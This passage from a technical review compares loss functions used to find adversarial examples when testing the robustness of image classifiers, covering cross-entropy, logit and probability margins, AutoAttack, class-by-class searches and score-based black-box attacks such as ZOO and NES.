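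Croce and Hein isolated the effect of logit scale. They took a published CIFAR-10 model, trained with a method called neural level sets, and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. All four versions have the same true robust accuracy. They then ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy with a budget of 0.031. Without rescaling, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

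Yu and Xu's measurements on the same model fit this result. The model's highest logit was often thousands above the next highest, and in some cases about 25,000 above it. Dividing a gap of 25,000 by 1,000 gives 25, which is safely below the limit for single precision.

### Rounding errors below the limit

Cross-entropy also overestimates the robustness of models whose logits are far from underflow. Yu and Xu compared three CIFAR-10 defences with very different leads. To correct the overestimate, they divide the logits at every step by the current lead, which keeps the lead at 1, and then compute cross-entropy. The table gives robust accuracy after 100 steps of PGD and the lowest figure on RobustBench at the time.

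| Defence | Lead of the highest logit | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Rescaled cross-entropy | Lowest on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | Below 1 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | Below 10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Neural level sets | Mostly above 103 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.06% | 39.77% |

Yu and Xu attribute the errors in the first two rows to rounding. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so it stores 1 + 0.000000002 as 1. With a lead of 20, a program that subtracts p_y from 1 therefore gets 0, even though it can still store the rival's probability. In a half-precision calculation for two classes, Yu and Xu found that the relative error in the gradient was smallest when the lead was about 1. PGD was also strongest when they held the lead near 1.

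However, one of their tests counts against rounding as the main cause at small leads. They repeated the search in half, single and double precision, and the accuracy measured by ordinary PGD hardly changed. Double precision makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller than single precision does, so it should have removed most of the problem if rounding were the main cause. Yu and Xu conclude only that higher precision is not a cure.

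The derivatives suggest another explanation. Dividing the logits by a constant changes the relative weights on the wrong classes, which changes the search direction even in exact arithmetic. Suppose a ten-class model has a runner-up 0.5 below the top logit and eight other classes 1.0 below it. Cross-entropy gives the runner-up only 17% of the upward push. Rescaling the logits to make the lead 1 raises that share to 25%. When the original lead is above 1, the same rescaling spreads the push more widely. This could account for much of the improvement, but it is an inference, and Yu and Xu did not test the two explanations against each other.

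*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replaces the fixed lead of 1 with a lead recalculated at each step. If the logits are multiplied by c, the important weight before the answer changes is c(1 − p_y), with p_y computed from the rescaled logits. This weight is small when c is close to zero or so large that softmax saturates. The paper finds the value of c in between that maximizes the weight, because a larger weight reduces the relative effect of a given rounding error. It derives separate rules for targeted searches and for images that the model already gets wrong.

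Recalculating the factor helped only slightly. In the paper's comparison, it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 percentage points relative to a fixed lead of 1, and it did marginally worse on both ImageNet models. Avoiding a badly scaled cross-entropy matters much more than finding the exact best scale.

### How a weak gradient makes a model look robust

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to lead a search to failures that exist. In a simple case, underflow, the search barely moves the image, so measured robust accuracy stays close to accuracy on unaltered images. In Croce and Hein's tests, the neural level sets model had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images and 78.94% under PGD with cross-entropy.

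The same problem can also arise unintentionally. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found it in networks with ordinary training and no special defence. Many images on which the attack failed had a cross-entropy below 10⁻⁸. Large weights can inflate the logits enough to make the loss this small, and the effect was smaller when training penalised large weights.

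They fixed this by rerunning the failed cases with targeted cross-entropy, aimed at the runner-up class. The derivatives explain why this works. At logits of (10, 0, 0), the targeted form has a derivative of about −1 with respect to the true logit and +1 with respect to the chosen rival's logit, nearly the same as the logit margin's derivatives.

On one small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 6.26% under ordinary PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 0.10% under the combined search. With the single-step fast gradient sign method, the combined search lowered accuracy from 28.66% to 9.93%. Ordinary PGD had as many random starts in total as the combined search, so extra attempts do not explain the PGD improvement. Part of the single-step method's gain may come from its second attempt.

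Comparing a gradient search with one that uses no gradients can reveal whether the gradients are misleading. On the neural level sets model, Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, reduced accuracy to 47.99%, while the gradient search with cross-entropy in the same test suite reduced it only to 79.67%. Square Attack uses less information, so it should not do so much better if the gradients are reliable.

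### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner's comparison used a different kind of search, for the smallest L2 perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. They minimised

distance + c · f

where f is the objective and the constant c sets its importance relative to the distance. For each image they tried 20 values of c by binary search, with 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, for each value.

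They tested seven versions of f on 1,000 random cases from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They combined each version with three ways of keeping pixel values between black and white. The results below are for randomly chosen target classes and one of these methods, a change of variables, which writes each pixel as a smooth function that cannot leave the allowed range. "Smoothed" means that the softplus function replaces the sharp cut-off at zero.

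| Objective | Success rate | Average L2 perturbation among successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| Probability margin, cut off at zero | 44% | 3.22 |
| Probability margin, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Logit margin, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.47 |
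| Logit margin, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

The probability margin has the smallest average perturbation, but only over the 44% of cases in which it succeeded, which were probably the easier ones. The logit margin's average covers every case. With the other two ways of handling pixel limits, the probability margin succeeded in 63% and 74% of cases, but its average perturbation rose to 8.99 and 15.06, compared with 4.11 and 3.41 for the logit margin.

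Carlini and Wagner explain the failures by the changing size of the gradient, which means that no single value of c works along the whole path. The search leaves the original image only if c times the slope of f outweighs the distance penalty. They report an average slope of about one millionth around the original image, so c has to be about a million. Near the closest adversarial image the slope is about one half, so the same c is a million times larger than necessary and the search lowers f without limiting the distance.

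They also checked why the slope changes so much. Along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, the target's logit changed almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, flat at the start and steep near the middle.

This explanation fits the objectives built on plain probabilities, whose weight on the target's logit is roughly proportional to p_t when p_t is tiny. Carlini and Wagner also apply it to cross-entropy, but it fits less well there because the weight of targeted cross-entropy is 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 at the start.

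The fifth objective adds to the doubt. Its printed formula, −log(2p_t − 2), is undefined for any probability below 1. If the intended formula was −log(2p_t), it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and so has the same gradient, yet its perturbations were 18% smaller. The paper does not explain this difference.

### AutoAttack and the choice of loss

Croce and Hein compared objectives on the more common task of finding any wrong answer within a fixed budget. They also designed Auto-PGD, a version of PGD, to remove the step size as a source of error.

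Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective. It does the same if the best value has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. The tester sets only the number of steps.

They ran it on 43 models from published defences, all built for L∞ budgets. The table compares it with the fixed-step version of PGD that most often gave the lowest accuracy.

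| Objective | Average robust accuracy, fixed-step PGD | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the objective from cross-entropy to the logit margin lowered the average by about 4.5 points, several times the effect of improving the steps. But three of the 43 models account for about three quarters of that drop. One is the neural level sets model, and another is the CIFAR-10 model whose robust accuracy fell from 89.48% to zero when Croce and Hein switched to a targeted logit objective. For the other 40 models, the average fell from about 53.3% to 52.2%.

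Cross-entropy is therefore usually a little weaker than the logit margin and occasionally useless, though it was slightly stronger on several models. Croce and Hein recommend the DLR mainly because its failures are less severe. With the best search for each objective, they found that the logit margin was up to 21 points worse than the DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. The choice of objective made little difference for models trained against L2 perturbations.

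AutoAttack's four searches are likely to fail on different models:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR, run against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a gradient search for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also run against nine targets.
- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 model runs per image.

Each gradient run has 100 steps. On the deterministic models, the targeted DLR search was always less than 12 points behind the best of the four searches, while the cross-entropy search was once 89 points behind. Square Attack was the strongest of the four on all nine MNIST models, so the other searches were still useful alongside the best gradient objective.

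### The probability margin on robust models

The probability margin, which did so badly in 2016, did very well in a later test. Xie and colleagues ran PGD and Auto-PGD on 29 of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench, using cross-entropy, the DLR, the logit margin and the probability margin as objectives. The probability margin gave the lowest robust accuracy on every model.

Its lead was small but grew with the number of classes. In Auto-PGD, replacing the best of the other three objectives with this one, a change to a single formula, lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.23 points on CIFAR-10, 0.52 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.22 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

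Xie and colleagues explain the result with an identity that follows from the table of weights. The gradient of the probability margin equals p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy plus p_w times the gradient of targeted cross-entropy for the strongest rival. Far from the boundary, p_y is large and the search pushes several wrong classes up at once, as cross-entropy does. As p_w approaches p_y, the weights on the other classes, pᵢ(p_y − p_w), shrink to zero and the search pushes up mainly the rival. For the cat picture, the share that goes to fox falls from 13% to about 1% when the logits reach 3.1, 2.9 and 1. The larger gains with more classes are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

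The probability margin was not always the best objective. Under ordinary PGD, Yu and Xu's rescaled cross-entropy gave a lower robust accuracy than the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models.

Xie and colleagues also built a complete search, the probability margin attack, around their objective. It follows only one of the two probabilities for the first 25 of its 100 steps, then the full margin. Its results were within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on all 29 models. They timed both attacks on one ImageNet model, where theirs took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328.

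Several differences between the two studies could explain why the probability margin failed in one and performed best in the other, but the optimiser alone is unlikely to be the cause. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, while Xie and colleagues used sign-based steps. When Xie and colleagues repeated their comparison with Adam on six models, all four objectives became weaker, but the probability margin was still the best.

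The form of the task is a more likely explanation. Carlini and Wagner's search had to balance the objective's gradient against a distance penalty, so it worked poorly when the gradient's size changed a lot. An attack with a fixed budget has no such penalty, and if it takes sign-based steps, the gradient's size hardly matters until rounding errors interfere.

The choice of target probably mattered too. A randomly chosen target can start with a far smaller probability than the runner-up, so its logit gets a correspondingly smaller weight. Carlini and Wagner's results fit this. With change of variables, the probability margin succeeded 80% of the time for the easiest target class, 44% for a random one and 18% for the hardest. The logit margin always succeeded for all three, so the targets were reachable.

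Model confidence is the remaining possible explanation. The 2016 network had ordinary training and 99.5% accuracy on an easy dataset, and its softmax slopes were initially tiny. The models in the later test had trained on adversarial examples, which tends to produce smaller gaps between logits. Yu and Xu, for example, measured gaps below 10 for TRADES. Xie and colleagues did not report the gaps for their 29 models. Neither study varied confidence while keeping the task the same, so any estimate of how much each factor contributed is an inference.

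If the computer stores the true-class probability as 1 and all the others as 0, every weight of the probability margin is 0, as for cross-entropy. PGD with the probability margin would therefore fail to move most images on the neural level sets model without rescaling, while the logit margin brought accuracy down to about 40%.

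## When a higher loss does not mean an error

A search can have a clear gradient at every step and still miss failures. The objective may be highest at an input that the model gets right, so even a perfect optimiser would return that input instead of a failure. The search may also stop at a local peak while a failure lies elsewhere within the budget. Cross-entropy has both problems. The logit margin is always highest at a failure if one exists, but it still has local peaks.

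### Why an upper bound helps training but not testing

Training needs a surrogate too, because the binary error signal provides no gradient to follow. The surrogate is usually required to be an upper bound on the signal. Cross-entropy meets this requirement once it is divided by ln 2, which gives −log₂ p_y, where p_y is the true-class probability. This value is at least 1 when the answer is wrong, because p_y is then at most 1/2, and at least 0 when the answer is right.

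The loss −log₂ p_y is an upper bound on the binary error signal, so lowering its average limits the number of errors. If it averages 0.05 over a set of images, the model gets at most 5% of them wrong. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that this guarantee works in only one direction. A tester wants to raise the error signal, and raising an upper bound on it need not raise the signal itself.

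Their example compares two possible outputs of a model with K classes. At point A, the correct class has probability 1/K + δ, one wrong class has 1/K − δ, and every other class has 1/K. At point B, the correct class has 0.5 − δ and a single wrong class has 0.5 + δ. For any small positive δ, the model is right at A and wrong at B. With δ = 0.0001, cross-entropy at B is 0.693 however many classes there are. At A it is 1.098 with three classes, 2.302 with ten and 6.812 with 1,000. A search that maximises cross-entropy therefore ranks A above B, even though only B is an error, and the gap in loss grows with the number of classes.

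The example describes outputs that softmax allows, so it does not show that A and B can both lie within the budget around one image. Liu and colleagues published two altered versions of a CIFAR-10 image which show that a trained network can produce such a pair.

If the maximum cross-entropy within the budget is below ln 2, the budget contains no failures, and if it is above ln K, the input that reaches the maximum is a failure.

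Robey and colleagues conclude that a tester should instead maximise a lower bound on the error. The targeted form of cross-entropy gives one, 1 + log₂ p_t, where p_t is the probability of the incorrect target class t. This bound is positive only when p_t is more than half, and the answer is then certainly wrong. However, the bound can also be negative when the answer is wrong. For example, it is −0.32 when the target class has a probability of 40% and the correct class 30%.

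*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) reports that no convex loss, cross-entropy included, is "adversarially consistent". This means that when a classifier faces an adversary, training that pushes the worst-case loss towards its minimum does not always push the worst-case error towards its minimum. A low worst-case loss still guarantees few errors, but when no model can reach a low loss, the model with the lowest loss may not have the fewest errors.

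### A linear model whose highest loss is a right answer

Robey and colleagues also give an example with a specific model and budget. The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes three logits: −x₂ for class 1, −x₁ for class 2 and x₁ for class 3. The original input is (0, −1), its correct class is 1, and the search may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

| Point | Change to the input | Logits | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Answer |
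|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.551 | −1.000 | Right |
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.970 | −0.200 | Right |
| Highest margin | (0.566, 0.566) | 0.434, −0.566, 0.566 | 0.920 | +0.131 | Wrong |

Moving straight up lowers the correct logit as far as possible but leaves both wrong logits at 0. Moving diagonally lowers the correct logit less but raises the class 3 logit above it.

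Robey and colleagues read the position of the cross-entropy maximum off a plot, but a short calculation confirms it. If the search moves sideways by s, the largest upward move left is u = √(0.64 − s²). Cross-entropy then rises and falls with

ln(eˢ + e⁻ˢ) + u − 1

As s grows from zero, the logarithm rises at the rate tanh s and u falls at the rate s/u. Since tanh s is less than s and u is less than 1, u always falls faster than the logarithm rises, so the maximum is at s = 0. The same reasoning holds for every budget below 1, and failures exist for every budget above 1/√2 (about 0.707). Between those two budgets, cross-entropy is highest at a right answer even though the budget allows wrong ones.

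More steps would not help a search that keeps the candidate with the highest cross-entropy. Checking the model's answer at every step might help, depending on where the search starts. From the original input, the pulls towards classes 2 and 3 cancel, so the gradient points straight up and the model answers correctly all along the path. If the search starts with a change of (0.5, 0) and takes small steps, it reaches the edge of the budget near (0.7, 0.4), where the model answers class 3. It then moves along the edge to (0, 0.8), where the answer is right again. A search that checks each candidate would record the class 3 error before reaching that point.

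### What the largest margin proves

Robey and colleagues prove that maximising the logit margin over all wrong classes and all allowed changes is equivalent to finding an error. The margin is therefore highest at an error whenever an allowed change can cause one.

1. For each wrong class j and each allowed change η, let M_j(η) be the logit of class j minus the logit of the correct class y at the changed input.
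2. Find the largest value of M_j(η) over every wrong class and every allowed change. Call the class and change that produce it j* and η*.
3. If this value is positive, class j* has a higher logit than y at the changed input. The answer there is wrong, so η* produces a failure.
4. If this value is negative, every other M_j(η) is negative too, because none of them is larger. The correct class then has the highest logit at every allowed input, so no failure exists.

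A value of exactly zero means a tie, and the result depends on whether the tester counts ties as errors. The proof does not depend on the shape of the model, so it covers deep networks as well as linear ones. It also works for any objective that is positive exactly when the model errs, including the probability margin and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). The result is therefore a reason to prefer these objectives to cross-entropy, but not to prefer one of them to another.

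Only step 4 requires the largest value. Any positive margin proves a failure, even if a larger one exists elsewhere. A negative margin proves the model safe only if no allowed change gives a higher one, and PGD cannot establish that for a deep network. Robey and colleagues say that the tester can now maximise the classification error directly with gradient methods. That is true of the problem they state, but gradient methods may still not find the maximum.

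It is less clear how often the two maxima differ on real images. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) mapped the true-class probability and the probability margin for six images. They added random perturbations within the budget, projected them onto two dimensions and interpolated between the results. For three images, the true-class probability was lowest in the same region where the strongest wrong class did best against the correct class. For the other three, the regions differed. Six images are too few to estimate a rate, and a two-dimensional map of random perturbations leaves out most of the space that PGD can search.

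The equivalence also applies only to individual inputs and does not hold for margins averaged over many inputs to compare models. Suppose model 1 is wrong on 99 of 100 inputs with a margin of +0.01 and right on the last with a margin of −100, while model 2 is right on all 100 with a margin of −0.1. The average margin is −0.99 for model 1 and −0.1 for model 2, so model 2 looks worse although it makes no errors.

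In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that this problem affects every continuous surrogate. A loss ranks all models in the same order as their worst-case error only if it is a positive multiple of the binary error signal, plus an optional amount that depends only on the correct label. They show that with cross-entropy, the logit margin and the DLR, a model with almost 100% worst-case error can have a lower worst-case loss than a model with no worst-case error. These results are about possible models, but Le, Dao and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that error and cross-entropy rank in opposite orders. A tester can use a surrogate to find failures, but should compare models by the number of failures.

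### Local peaks

An objective with its maximum in the right place can still mislead a search that only climbs. Gowal and colleagues show this with a linear model that has a single input number and three classes. Some specific numbers reproduce the picture they draw. Let the change δ run from −1 to 1, let class 0 be correct, and let the logit differences be

z₁ − z₀ = −1 + 0.8δ and z₂ − z₀ = −1 − 1.2δ

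Failures exist only near the left end, where class 2 is 0.2 ahead of the correct class. At the right end, class 1 is still 0.2 behind the correct class. The logit margin is the larger of z₁ − z₀ and z₂ − z₀, and its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. A search that starts to the left of 0 finds the failure, but one that starts to the right climbs to the right end and stops at an input that is still classified correctly. With a random start, each search succeeds half the time, and at least one of two searches succeeds 75% of the time. Running a separate search on each difference succeeds every time. Gowal and colleagues draw a second case in which the failing side of the V is much narrower, and two searches on the margin succeed only 25% of the time.

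Cross-entropy does better than the margin with these numbers. It takes both wrong classes into account, and the steeper slope of class 2 outweighs that of class 1 until δ reaches about 0.20. A search that starts between 0 and 0.20 therefore moves left to the failure under cross-entropy, but under the margin it moves right and gets stuck without finding a failure. With cross-entropy, the chance of success rises to 60% for one attempt and 84% for two. The margin does better with other slopes, so neither objective is always better for local search.

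To see how common local peaks are, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear models of this kind, drawing every weight and bias between −1 and 1. With three classes and two restarts, PGD found a failure for 96.16% of the inputs that had one. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. Targeting each wrong class in turn succeeded on every input. In models with more classes, PGD also did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable. This matters because few wrong classes are reachable in a robust model.

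### One search per wrong class

Targeting each class solves the linear case because it replaces one difficult maximisation with several easy ones. In a linear model, the difference between two logits is a linear function of the input, and the usual budgets are convex, meaning they contain the line segment between any two of their points. A linear function on a convex set has no local maximum below the global one, so a search can reach the maximum from any starting point. One search per wrong class gives the largest margin for each class, and the largest of those is the global maximum that the equivalence requires.

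The logit margin is the highest of these linear functions at each point, so it has separate peaks, like the two arms of the V. Cross-entropy on a linear model has a similar shape. Gowal and colleagues prove that their method, MultiTargeted, finds the best perturbation in at most K − 1 searches if the model is linear everywhere within the budget.

This guarantee does not hold for deep networks, because each logit difference can have several local maxima. A search for one class may then get stuck, and dividing a fixed number of restarts among the classes leaves fewer attempts for each. Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed than searching class by class, and show that shifting the input slightly can reverse the result.

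The researchers expected their method to work best on networks that are nearly linear around each image. To measure linearity, they computed the gradients of the logits at 100 random points near each of ten test images and checked how closely the directions agreed. The CIFAR-10 networks, which had been trained on adversarial examples, were close to linear, but Mądry's MNIST network was not. The robust accuracies fit this pattern. Both methods in the table used the same number of gradient steps, and the researchers tuned ordinary PGD for each model.

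| Model | Ordinary PGD | One wrong class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry's group | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's group | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |

These differences are small because the searches were very long, with 180,000 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10. With shorter searches, the advantage is often larger. When Croce and Hein compared the targeted and untargeted forms of the DLR, the targeted form gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models outside MNIST. For the 24 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, the median reduction was 2.75 percentage points and the largest was 12.48. Some of this came from extra computation, since the targeted form had nine runs and the untargeted form had five. On MNIST, the untargeted form did better on six of nine models, which agrees with Gowal and colleagues' result.

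The choice of loss can also change a comparison between defences. Gowal and colleagues tested two published ImageNet networks, one of which had added layers meant to remove adversarial noise. That one looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust when the search targeted each of the strongest wrong classes.

A full search needs one run per incorrect class, which means nine runs per image on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. Testers usually target only the classes with the highest logits on the original image, as AutoAttack does with nine. This loses the guarantee even for linear models, because the only reachable class may have a low logit on the original image. Still, targeting a few classes often works in practice. Gowal and colleagues found that targeting just the top two beat ordinary PGD on three of four CIFAR-10 models and all three ImageNet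 models, with the same amount of computation.

Robey and colleagues turned their equivalence into a similar method, the best targeted attack (BETA). For each wrong class, it searches for a perturbation that maximises that class's logit margin, then returns the one with the highest margin. They used RMSprop, a standard optimiser, with 30 steps and a single start. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models of the time, robust accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, and BETA ran 5.11 times faster on average.

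This is good evidence for searching class by class, but weaker evidence for the logit margin. Robey and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR for 30 steps, and it gave slightly lower accuracy than BETA on eight of the nine models and the same accuracy on the ninth.

### Changing the objective during a run

Switching objectives partway through a single run is a remedy that takes less computation. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) first tested cross-entropy, the logit margin and the DLR separately on 25 published models. Each search ran for 100 steps from the original image. The margin gave the lowest robust accuracy on 22 models, cross-entropy on two, and they tied on one. Cross-entropy was more than a point better than the margin on one CIFAR-10 model and more than six points worse on another. The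 researchers saw no way to tell in advance which objective would work best on a given model.

They then ran 50 steps with cross-entropy, followed by 50 with the margin, starting from the image the first 50 had produced. The combined run beat the better of the two objectives on all 25 models, by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, about 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Switching between the margin and the DLR gained almost nothing, presumably because the two objectives are similar.

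On all 15 CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was lower when the search used cross-entropy before the margin than when it used them in the reverse order. This may be because cross-entropy responds to several wrong classes at once, so the search is less likely to pursue a class early that cannot become the top prediction, as in the one-dimensional example. The margin can then focus the search on the strongest wrong class. Antoniou and colleagues measured how far the image moved at each step for three models. With a single objective, the steps soon became short as the search settled near that objective's peak. Switching objectives moved the search away from the peak, and the steps suddenly became longer.

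Most of the gain comes from using two different objectives. The researchers ran 50 steps of cross-entropy and 50 steps of the margin separately, each starting from the original image, and counted a failure if either run found one. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, this gained an average of 0.77 points over the better single objective. Starting the second run where the first had stopped added another 0.28 points. Maximising a weighted sum of the two objectives worked less well than either arrangement.

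Antoniou and colleagues also give a linear example in which the margin objective gets stuck and cross-entropy succeeds, but the example does not work with the numbers in the paper. With the printed weights, input and budget of 0.4, the largest possible margin is −0.12, so no failure exists and neither objective can succeed. The results on the 25 models do not depend on this example.

Liu and colleagues divide the search into more stages. Their method, sequential difference maximisation, first lowers only the true-class probability. Later stages maximise the probability margin divided by a second quantity. While the answer is right, that quantity in stage n is the gap between the probabilities of the strongest wrong class and the class ranked nth. Raising the ratio brings the strongest wrong class closer to the correct class and lowers the probability of the nth class, so that less probability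 goes to classes that cannot win. In stage 2, the strongest wrong class and the nth class are the same, so the gap is zero apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the stage simply maximises the probability margin. After five stages, the cycle starts again from the latest image.

In their 2025 experiments, Liu and colleagues attacked networks from five training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 1,000 steps per search. On average, the staged search produced an error rate 3.49 percentage points higher than PGD, 2.80 points higher than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 1.57 points higher than Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR. Replacing Auto-PGD with the staged search in AutoAttack raised the error rate by an average of 1.18 points (0.84 for L∞ budgets and 1.53 for L2 budgets). This last comparison favours the staged search, which used 1,000-step searches while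 AutoAttack kept its default of 100 steps per run. Liu and colleagues did not compare the staged search on its own with its closest alternative, a search that targets each class in turn.

Both methods first lower the probability of the true class and then raise that of another class. The probability margin attack also starts by using only one of the two probabilities. These results suggest that the best direction far from the decision boundary differs from the best direction close to it. However, changing direction may help in general, and none of the experiments separates the two explanations.

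Alternating between objectives does not fully replace running one search per class. The tests by Antoniou and colleagues and by Croce and Hein share five CIFAR-10 models. On these models, a 100-step run that alternated between three objectives gave robust accuracies 0.33 to 1.02 points higher than AutoAttack's. AutoAttack's targeted DLR search came within 0.07 points of the full suite on each model, but it can take up to 900 steps per image.

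### How much cross-entropy misses in practice

Cross-entropy is still useful as a test objective. Croce and Hein kept it in AutoAttack partly because it gave strong results on models that add randomness.

Misplaced maxima may explain only a small part of cross-entropy's poor results on ordinary models. When Yu and Xu rescaled the logits at each step, cross-entropy came within 0.3 points of the lowest known accuracy on all three CIFAR-10 defences they tested. Rescaled cross-entropy is still only an upper bound on the error, so Robey and colleagues' objection applies to it too. If misplaced maxima had hidden many failures on these models, rescaling should not have worked so well. But the evidence covers only three models, and rescaling also changes which wrong classes the search tends to reach.

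Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD using ordinary cross-entropy with the full AutoAttack on 25 CIFAR-10 models, with a budget of 8/255. The cross-entropy attack overestimated robust accuracy by less than five points for 16 models, including Mądry's at 0.71, and by between 7.9 and 89.5 points for the other nine. These gaps include the effects of vanishing gradients and badly scaled logits as well as misplaced maxima and local peaks.

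The large gaps were mostly in defences whose published results were also too high. Eight of the nine models on which cross-entropy did badly came from papers that had reported a robust accuracy more than ten points above AutoAttack's, compared with one of the other 16. Croce and Hein note that most papers had relied on PGD or weaker attacks, so the original tests may have failed for the same reasons as cross-entropy. Small gaps on well-studied models are therefore little reassurance to someone testing a new defence with cross-entropy alone.

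## Searching with confidence scores but no gradients

Many models run behind a web service that returns class probabilities but no gradients. A score-based search finds which changes to an input help by running the model on changed inputs (each run is a query) and comparing the scores. Researchers judge a search by how many queries it needs as well as how often it succeeds, because services limit queries or charge for them.

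### What a small fall in probability is worth

Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, the strongest wrong class 0.06, and the remaining classes a total of 0.04. Two possible changes to the image both lower the correct class's probability to 0.88. Change A raises the strongest wrong class to 0.08, while change B lowers it to 0.055 and raises the total for the remaining classes to 0.065.

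| Objective | Original | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary error signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One minus the true-class probability | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Probability margin | −0.84 | −0.80 | −0.825 |
| Logit margin | −2.71 | −2.40 | −2.77 |

The model's answer is correct in every column, so neither query helps a search guided by errors alone. A score-based search keeps change A under every continuous objective and change B under all but the logit margin, which falls because the rival class loses a larger fraction of its probability than the correct class does.

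Confidence scores let a search combine small gains into an error. For example, a tester might have 22 separate changes, each of which moves 0.02 of probability from the correct class to the rival when added and does the reverse when subtracted. Adding all 22 produces an error, with the correct class at 0.46 and the rival at 0.50, but adding only 21 produces a tie. A score-based search can find all 22 signs in at most 44 queries in total. Randomly guessing all 22 signs succeeds about once in 4.2 million tries, and the binary error signal stays at 0 until then.

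A search that only compares candidates depends only on how the objective ranks them. One minus the true-class probability and cross-entropy rank candidates the same way, so they lead to the same search.

### Estimating the gradient from score differences

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the gradient one pixel value at a time. They raise the value by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and divide the difference in the objective f by the distance between the two points:

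slope ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

They set h to 0.0001 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. If the objective is −2.70798 after raising the pixel by h and −2.70812 after lowering it by h, the estimated slope is 0.00014 / 0.0002, or 0.7.

A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, two per value. ZOO instead picks 128 values at random, estimates the slope for each and updates only those values. For ImageNet, it also searches over a 32-by-32 perturbation, which has 3,072 values, and enlarges it to the size of the image.

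ZOO uses Carlini and Wagner's formulation, but the original objective needs logits, so Chen and colleagues compute the logit margin from log-probabilities. They call the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's finding that the plain probability margin often failed in the same formulation.

On CIFAR-10, the untargeted search succeeded on every image, with perturbations about 11% larger than those of the gradient-based original. On 150 ImageNet images, it succeeded 88.9% of the time, with a limit of 1,500 steps, or about 384,000 queries, per image. A harder targeted run changed the model's label for an image from "bagel" to "grand piano". The probability of "bagel" fell from 97% to about 0.6%, while that of "grand piano" rose from 0.0006% to just over 0.6%, which made it the top class. This is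 a success under a margin objective, even though the model assigns the wrong class very little probability.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses natural evolution strategies (NES) to change all the pixels at once.

1. Draw a random direction u, with one normally distributed number per pixel value.
2. Run the model on x + σu and x − σu, where σ is 0.001.
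3. Multiply u by the difference between the two objective values.
4. Average the results over many directions and divide by 2σ.

For small σ, the difference in step 3 is about 2σ(u · g), where g is the true gradient. The estimate is therefore the average of (u · g)u, which approaches g as the number of directions grows. With only a few directions, the estimate is very rough, but it doesn't point downhill, because its dot product with g is the average of (u · g)², which is never negative. This guarantee no longer holds once PGD keeps only the signs of the estimate's components.

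Ilyas and colleagues estimate the gradient at each step from 50 noisy copies of the image and use it to maximise the probability of a chosen target class. The gradient is tiny when the target is improbable, but this doesn't shrink the steps because projected gradient descent (PGD) uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient. On 1,000 ImageNet images with random targets and an L∞ perturbation limit of 0.05, the search succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries.

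### Keeping a change only if the score improves

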